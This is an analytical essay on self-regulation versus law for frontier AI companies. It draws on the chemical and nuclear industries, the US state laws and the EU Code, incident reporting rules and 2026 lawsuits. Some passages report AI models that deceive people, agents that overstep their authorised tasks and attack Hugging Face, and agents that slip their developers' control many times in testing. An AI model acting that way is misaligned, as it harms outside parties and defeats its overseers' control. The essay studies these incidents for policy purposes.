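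The profits in the table also leave out harm to the public. If each missing filter does outsiders an expected 10 a year in harm, the firms' choices stay the same, because neither firm bears that harm. And if both firms earned 7 instead of 4 without the filters, they would have no commercial reason to make a pact. Self-regulation for profit can deal only with harms that eventually hurt the industry itself.

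Real executives are more complicated than this. Larkfield's chief executive may care enough about safety to give up 2 a year for it, in which case conscience has the same effect as a fine. But Larkfield still earns 2 while Moorgate earns 8, and Moorgate can spend the difference on computing power and staff. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its general promise to pause.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

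In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

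The codes required each company to have a programme for reducing waste, but did not specify how much waste to cut. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explained the approach, because it often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

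King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size have had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size in the same part of the industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and about 160 by 1996.

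Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in some calculations they improved more slowly. This gap disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms and facilities, so they warn against concluding that the programme made members worse. They are more confident that it did not make members better than non-members.

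The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A trade association could have presented this as proof that its programme worked, and only the comparison with non-members shows otherwise. The programme may have helped indirectly, since non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, perhaps because of closer public scrutiny. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made those emissions look higher at the start. The study measured only emissions, while some of the programme's codes covered other matters, such as emergency planning.

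King and Lenox think membership hid careless firms, because customers and neighbours could no longer tell them from careful ones when both belonged to the programme. They also point out that the association was protecting the industry's reputation, and an industry can improve its reputation by changing what people think as well as by polluting less. Gunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had found similar weaknesses and recommended a different approach to regulating the industry.

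By 2002, the association had toughened the programme. It had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that third parties verified, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Nick Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, called this "remarkable", even if the industry had started the programme to avoid extensive regulation. A weak scheme can therefore improve, but this one took more than a decade and some embarrassing research, which was possible only because the law had forced factories to publish their emissions.

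### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for INPO, which inspects their plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees (1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to describe a transformation in the industry's safety standards and management, and calls the success of its self-regulation surprising.

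INPO had several advantages that Responsible Care lacked. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, attributes much of INPO's effectiveness to its work with plant workers, managers and senior executives. Its first chief executive was a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an extraordinary safety record. INPO could also hurt a member that ignored it. Under American law, nuclear plants in effect insure one another against accidents, so each operator pays for the others' carelessness. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says it would be nearly impossible for a plant to get insurance without joining INPO and accepting its inspections.

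The nuclear industry also had a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They call the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Rees. They also note that the industry had few companies and that government regulation limited economic competition between them. In the terms of the table above, dropping a safeguard did not win a company many customers from its rivals.

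Unlike King and Lenox, Rees could not compare members with non-members, because INPO inspected every American plant. The accident also brought more regulation and tougher enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* stresses. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) suggests that ending the industry's favourable regulatory and political treatment made American plants safer. INPO may deserve much of the credit, but it always operated alongside a strong regulator, so its record cannot show that self-regulation would have succeeded alone.

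### Promises made under a regulator's eye

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, come closest to testing how the law affects promises. They studied under what conditions American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act improved after committing to self-regulation, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions.

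These two results are compatible because a facility can be closely observed without being threatened. A company that volunteers under observation alone may believe in the aim, while one that signs to escape punishment may do the minimum. This suggests that officials should steadily inspect the whole industry rather than tell one company to sign or face a penalty.

Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation did least where improvement was most needed. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". Their evidence concerns air pollution, for which regulators had decades of experience and established measurements. Regulators of frontier AI would start with much less experience and fewer established measurements.

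### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Andrew King later described what effective schemes have in common, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* They draw on pressure from campaigning organisations or the threat of regulation. They evaluate members clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for changing the rules as circumstances change. The nuclear case adds two further conditions, broad coverage and weak competition. As of December 2026, frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

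| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Companies graded themselves | INPO's inspectors visited every plant | Mostly self-assessment; a few outside evaluators by invitation; six companies have agreed to hire auditors |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Loss of insurance; a report to the regulator | None under the accord |
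| Coverage | About a third of chemical facilities | Every American nuclear plant | Six companies under the accord; no Chinese developers |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Collected emissions data but did not enforce the codes | Could order a shutdown | None enforces the accord; some laws penalise related failures |
| Competition between members | Strong | Weak | Very strong |
| Forum for revising rules | Frequent industry meetings | The operators' own institute | Frontier Model Forum and meetings under the accord |

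Frontier AI best meets the condition that companies have a forum, which is also the condition Responsible Care met. The chemical companies held thousands of meetings a year, where careful firms could advise or shame careless ones, but members still improved no faster than outsiders.

Monitoring is improving, though Karpf doubts that it can work without the legal power that bank supervisors have. An evaluator at Anthropic works beside people whose starting pay can be about $400,000 a year, according to Karpf's account of job advertisements. He argues that someone with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, and so has a reason not to offend the company. Public funding for evaluators at competitive salaries would reduce the temptation. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, suggests that auditors report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders.

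Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in two helpful ways. A few companies matter most, so they can watch one another, and a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all. But nuclear operators were not racing to build a more powerful reactor every few months. They also had a regulator that could close a plant, and an insurance arrangement that made each of them pay for the others' mistakes. An AI version might require the companies to insure one another's models, which no frontier company has offered to do. In most other respects, frontier AI in late 2026 is closer to the chemical industry of the early 1990s.

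### Companies that held back in 2026

Frontier companies have nevertheless shown restraint. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

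This is good evidence for defenders of self-regulation. The model failed OpenAI's test, and the company gave up a planned product without a regulator ordering it to. It did so even though Anthropic was, in Karpf's view, winning the commercial race, which must have made the delay harder to accept. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. The episode therefore does not show what OpenAI would do if no acceptable replacement were close.

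Two months later Anthropic delayed a different stage, pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It had planned to start pretraining its next model in November but postponed this by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related projects, which will probably be a greater sacrifice than making an announcement.

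The delay binds only Anthropic. Its competitors can keep training, so the delay probably does little to slow the field. It may still be worthwhile for other reasons. For example, if better security keeps a thief from copying the weights, that benefit does not depend on what rivals do.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters comparison that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. The company has therefore committed to less than a quarter of the wait it recommends for everyone. This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because a 90-day wait sets a company back far less if its rivals have to wait too. But it does suggest how much competition limits restraint, even at a company whose chief executive believes more is necessary.

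Parekh also mentions that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This is only weak evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution, because the same essay contained proposals for legislation that might help Anthropic, and share prices can move for many reasons in one morning.

All these decisions are imperfect evidence, because outsiders mostly learn about restraint when a company wants them to or when a journalist finds out. Outsiders have no list of the models that failed a test and went on sale anyway, so they cannot say how often companies hold back when they should. Even a complete list for 2026 would cover only one year, in which delays lasted weeks. It could not show how a company would behave if its safeguards needed two more years of work and a rival was about to overtake it.

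### Replacing law, preceding it or adding to it

To replace law, commitments would have to hold even when keeping them is expensive and the company has changed its mind. The evidence from other industries is not encouraging. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program had no sanctions and made no visible difference to its members' emissions. INPO, in the nuclear power industry, seems to have succeeded, but it had a regulator's backing. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement, although they did not test replacement directly, because every facility they studied was already subject to the Clean Air Act. Competition is stronger in frontier AI than in any of these industries, and accidents could be worse, so the case for replacing law with commitments is weaker.

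A defender of voluntary commitments could answer that they should be compared with the laws legislators would really pass, which may be late, badly drafted or out of date within a year. This is the best remaining argument for replacing law with commitments, and its strength depends on the bill. A law that requires a useless test could do more harm than a decent promise. The argument is much less persuasive against a law that requires a company to publish accurate information, because such a law would have helped even in 2023, whatever tests the company was using.

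Voluntary commitments are better at filling the gap before a law passes than at replacing the law. Six companies signed the accord in September and agreed on dates by early December, while most bills take far longer. The trial period can also show legislators how long an audit takes and what it costs. But the temporary arrangement can become a reason to do nothing, which may be how some chemical companies first saw Responsible Care. A company can show that it means its promise to be temporary by saying which bill it supports, publishing the records that legislators would need, and accepting a date after which it will admit that the voluntary approach has failed. In his essay, Amodei does part of this by naming the duties he wants in law and describing Anthropic's own actions as first steps towards them.

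The evidence best supports using voluntary commitments to add to a law. Short and Toffel found that facilities kept their promises better when inspectors were watching the whole industry. A law can set the minimum, and a careful company can promise more, such as the 14-day wait. The law matters most for companies that would promise nothing or that already have a record of breaking rules.

Legislators can also decide separately for each safety measure whether a voluntary commitment is enough. A company has a strong reason to do much of the work of guarding its model weights without being told to, because they are its most valuable property, though perhaps not enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. Filters that prevent embarrassing answers also please customers. A company gains much less from publishing a harsh audit, reporting a near miss that nobody else noticed, or holding back a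 finished model while a competitor sells one. It usually benefits from skipping these measures, so a promise to take them needs to be backed by a penalty.

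## Turning voluntary practice into law

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now attached penalties to several safety measures that frontier AI companies first took by choice. Writing a voluntary practice into law is called codification.

California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois adds a yearly audit by outsiders. Under the European Union's co-regulation approach, companies and independent experts helped shape a detailed code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act.

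| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models; the safety duties apply to the most capable, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |
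| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | Publish a framework and follow it; report on new models; report incidents | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | Assess and limit severe risks; send a framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office; report incidents |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for whistleblowing and state disclosure; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
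| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Similar to the other two states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the state laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, wherever the developer is based. Only a few models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard.

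### Publish a framework and follow it

SB 53 grew out of the failure of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the 2024 expert survey, was a lead writer of the group's report. The report strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener then amended SB 53 to reflect it, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53.

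The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. Nearly all of this was already in at least some companies' voluntary frameworks.

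The law sets no thresholds of its own, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's 2026 framework, written partly for this law, uses almost the same figures, so in this case the law probably influenced the company.

Two rules give the framework legal force. A large developer can be fined for not following it, and a developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without the model report it had promised and received some bad publicity. A large developer that did the same in California now would risk a penalty.

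The company can still change its framework without warning, but it must publish any important change, with a justification, within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken the framework in secret. Suppose Larkfield's framework allows attackers to succeed on at most 5% of their requests for dangerous biology. Larkfield could still raise the limit to 15%, release a model the same day, and publish its reasons four weeks later.

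New York's legislators began with a tougher bill. The version they passed in June 2025 forbade releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after lobbying from the tech industry. She signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

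The final RAISE Act follows California's approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the Act also reaches fewer companies, because it defines a large developer by revenue instead of computing power. But a new office inside the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the Act, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York kept this provision, which California lacks. If frameworks prove vague, the office may be able to demand more detail without a new statute.

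### Adding an outside auditor

Illinois started from the same text and added the annual independent audit that SB 1047 would have required. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the material it needs, and must follow the developer's security rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also regulates what the auditor reports and what the developer publishes (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

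A developer in Illinois must both hire an auditor and give it access. This addresses some of the complaints about the White House accord of September 2026, which promised an independent auditor without defining independence.

The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The experts in the 2024 survey rated a different kind of audit, in which outsiders judge whether a model is safe before its release. An Illinois auditor could confirm that Larkfield ran every attack its framework called for and counted the successes honestly, but this would not establish whether 5% is a safe limit or whether next month's model will meet it.

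Even so, a check on procedure is worth having. It could have caught the eleven months when Anthropic's biology filters were not running on its contractors' chats. It would also reveal things that published documents do not.

No other American law requires such audits yet, but more may do so. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would have to hire. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar scheme. Licensing would settle which auditors count as qualified, but it would also give the licensing agency a lot of influence over which critics get access to the companies.

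### Co-regulation: the EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", test their models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are general, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI details how to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last deals with severe risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

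The Commission's AI Office started the drafting on 30 September 2024. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, including model developers, smaller businesses, academics and civil-society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act.

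Research entered the text largely through the people who drafted it. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures. Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, was a vice-chair of the group on company governance, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency. The finished safety chapter includes versions of most of the eight measures that did best in the 2024 survey, such as risk assessment before release, outside evaluators, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. That overlap may reflect the survey's influence, but those measures were popular before anyone surveyed experts about them.

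Company practice shaped the chapter's basic structure. Its first duty is to write a "Safety and Security Framework" with risk tiers and planned responses. Anthropic and OpenAI first published this kind of document in 2023, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and sixteen companies promised one at Seoul. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected that this gave them better access than everyone else. It probably did, although it is hard to see how the chairs could have learned what was workable without talking to the companies at length.

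Several things changed between the drafts:

- The first draft named six systemic risks, among them large-scale discrimination. The final Code names four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For anything else, including threats to fundamental rights, the company works through a process to decide whether the risk is systemic. Bias and discrimination had been one of the four risks in the 2024 survey, so this was a real demotion.
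- The second draft attached performance indicators to many of the measures, and the third dropped most of them.
- The Code requires independent outside evaluators, but with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.
- Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office. They have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

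The last point is the biggest difference from California. A European official may read far more than a Californian journalist can, but the European public may see less. Mistral, for example, signed the Code but has not published the framework it promised at Seoul. If one of its models falls under the safety chapter, the company must give the AI Office a framework, but the public may still not see it.

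Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed all three chapters of the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, especially the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

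An amendment to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models in August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

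The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Voluntary commitments provide no such power to halt a model. The Commission has had this power for only four months, so there is very little experience of how it will be used.

### One measure from survey to statute: incident reporting

Incident reporting was one of the top-rated measures in the 2024 survey and is now a legal duty in several places. But these laws require much less than the version the experts rated.

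| Step | What counts as an incident | Who is told | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2024 | Harms, near misses and security threats | Governments or other relevant bodies | Not specified |
| Company policies, 2026 | OpenAI: whatever the law requires, and other cases at its discretion. Anthropic: confirmed breaches of its policy that pose a material safety risk | OpenAI: authorities, and possibly others. Anthropic: its board, and possibly the public | Largely up to the company |
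| New York bill, June 2025 | Critical harm, or signs of a greater risk of it, such as stolen weights or a critical failure of controls | State authorities | 72 hours |
| California, in force 2026 | Mostly events that kill or injure someone | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, final version | Close to California's definition | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
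| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disrupted infrastructure; serious security breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's law mostly leaves out near misses. It counts stolen weights or a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if death or injury results. One category applies even if no one is hurt, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This definition excludes many events from which other developers could learn.

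New York's original bill was closer to what the experts had in mind. Its definition of a safety incident included the escape or theft of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, according to the National Law Review. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the definitions in all three states are now nearly identical.

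There is a fair argument for a narrow definition, because AI agents misbehave often during testing and an office with a few staff would be overwhelmed if it received every odd log entry within three days. A law could instead require companies to report serious harm within days and to send a list of near misses every quarter. California already requires companies to send it regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and they could send the list through the same channel.

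The deadlines also differ in when they start, not just in length. California gives the developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has "made or reached the determination" that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

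Suppose Larkfield's monitors flag something strange on 1 March, and its staff conclude on 20 March that it was a critical incident. New York's report is due three days later, on 23 March. California's is due 15 days after the company "discovered" the incident, which means 16 March if discovery happened when the monitors flagged it, or 4 April if it happened when the investigation ended. New York's report may therefore be due after California's despite the shorter reporting period, and a developer can delay it further by investigating slowly.

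Finally, the purpose of incident reporting has changed. Many respondents in the 2024 survey were thinking of the way aviation shares lessons. California keeps the reports confidential. Its Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly anonymised summary by 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. In New York, companies report the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether they were using the model internally, according to IRMI. This may be enough to alert an official, but an engineer at another company who wants to avoid the same mistake will need much more detail.

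The high scores from 2024 therefore should not be quoted in support of these particular laws. The laws do create the legal duty that the experts assumed, and might provide the competent regulator, but the experts were rating a system that collects and shares reports of near misses.

### What codification can get wrong

Requiring companies by law to publish a safety framework could entrench weak practice. When SaferAI graded twelve frameworks in 2025, the median score was 18%. A legal requirement could make that level seem acceptable, and a company that has met it may feel less pressure to do more.

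The state laws are less exposed to this than a detailed statute would be, because they specify which topics a framework must cover but let its content change. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and collect evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must also review the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer every year, though only the legislature can change them. The definitions will probably need changing, because a threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only a few leading models now but could cover hundreds by 2030. A dangerous model trained more efficiently could also stay below the threshold.

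**Rewarding vague frameworks.** This problem is more serious because it follows from the law's design. If Larkfield promises that attackers will succeed on at most 5% of requests, and they succeed on 6%, it has broken its framework and the state can fine it. Moorgate promises only "appropriate safeguards", so the state could almost never show that it had broken its framework. Larkfield's lawyers would therefore have good reason to advise removing the 5% limit.

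In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cyber capability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI said the framework required them only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. The dispute was over how to read a framework that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. The accusation does not appear to have led to a penalty.

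Anthropic and OpenAI have written legal frameworks separate from their voluntary safety policies. A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents, since the laws require particular topics in a particular form. But the split also lets it keep its more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy, which no attorney general enforces.

The obvious remedy is a minimum standard for the content. The EU Code goes furthest: it calls for measurable risk tiers, and the AI Office can tell a company that its framework is inadequate. New York's new office could do something similar by regulation. California's ban on misleading statements gives some protection, since a company that describes its safeguards as strong needs to be able to show that they are, but the ban doesn't help when a company says very little.

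The history of the RAISE Act supports the worry that large companies will write the rules. After lobbying, the maximum fine for a first offence fell to a tenth of the original amount. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach, which it calls "reverse federalism", as the basis for a national standard. This suggests that the company does not expect such rules to hurt it.

A company's endorsement alone is poor evidence that a law is weak. A company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law requires one, and it gains when a less careful rival has to do the same. The revenue threshold also exempts small firms from the main duties, which weakens the usual objection that large companies use regulation to keep out new competitors. Illinois still added an audit requirement. The clearest sign of undue influence is when lawmakers remove a provision after private lobbying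 without giving a public reason, and New York's removal of larger fines comes close to that.

A $1 million fine is too small for a large company. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue is 15 times as large for the first company and 600 times as large for the second.

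Suppose Larkfield has grown to $2 billion in revenue, and skipping a required test would let it release a model three weeks early and earn an extra $30 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $60 million, which would make skipping the test unprofitable as long as the chance of being caught is above one half.

Defenders of the state laws can answer that the limit on fines applies to each violation, so fines for several failures could add up, and that no court has yet decided how to count violations. They can also argue that a company publicly found to have lied about catastrophic risk would lose more from departing customers and private lawsuits than from the fine. These are fair points, but they rely partly on the same reputational pressure that the laws were supposed to reinforce. Raising the maximum fine to a share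 of revenue would be simpler.

### The first tests in court

The first big test came when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Those who went to court mostly relied on laws older and broader than SB 53.

LASST, a legal non-profit, was the first to sue OpenAI, on 29 September. Its central claim is that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on California's computer-crime law, which it seeks to enforce through the state's Unfair Competition Law. It also cites a section of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

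LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief officials and the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). A court may well decide that this is not enough of an injury, and the claim could fail without any ruling on OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

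On 12 November Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same competition law. The complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes a series of incidents besides the Hugging Face one, involving several companies' models.

California's suit is the most important of the three. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rests, according to its title page, on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The title page does not mention SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law allows a plaintiff to rely on breaches of other statutes.

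One possible reason is the narrow definition of an incident. Nobody was killed or injured at Hugging Face, so California would have had to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. That argument is plausible, but harder to make than the argument that OpenAI misled the public.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure came out of an investigation that used subpoenas. A broader reporting duty might have brought these near misses to the state's attention much earlier.

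The most interesting allegation for people who write or rely on voluntary commitments is that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If a court accepts this, a company's safety statements can create legal liability even where no AI statute requires the company to make them. That would make promises more valuable, because breaking one would cost money, but it would also give lawyers another reason to keep them vague.

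OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), said that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major lab has found. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, which gives the second claim some support, but it would be a better argument for investigating the other labs than a defence of OpenAI.

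Bot Mutiny reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court in September to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, and that the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over risks to consumers.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress has not passed a law that would replace these state rules. In July 2025 it rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Bonta had opposed the ban in several letters to congressional leaders. According to IAPP, the White House is seeking to limit state AI laws under a December 2025 executive order, through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. New York still enacted its law after the order, and Illinois followed.

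The states have left room for federal rules. New York's new office can accept a federal law or federal guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. If Congress does act, the most important choice is whether states may set stricter rules than the federal ones. A weak federal law that barred stricter state rules would cancel Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

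A more immediate threat is xAI's lawsuit against a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to a legal commentary by Sokhansanj, xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic have not sued and have posted their summaries. xAI has also challenged Colorado's AI law in court, and a judge's order in April 2026 put enforcement on hold, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

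Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that an appeals court could rule so broadly in the California case that other transparency laws would be struck down along with AB 2013. The duty to publish a framework looks the most vulnerable, because it requires a company to tell the public its views on risk. A requirement to report incidents confidentially to a state office is probably easier to defend, and a law against hacking does not compel anyone to say anything. If xAI wins, states that want to keep their safety rules may have to rely more on inspection and less on publication.
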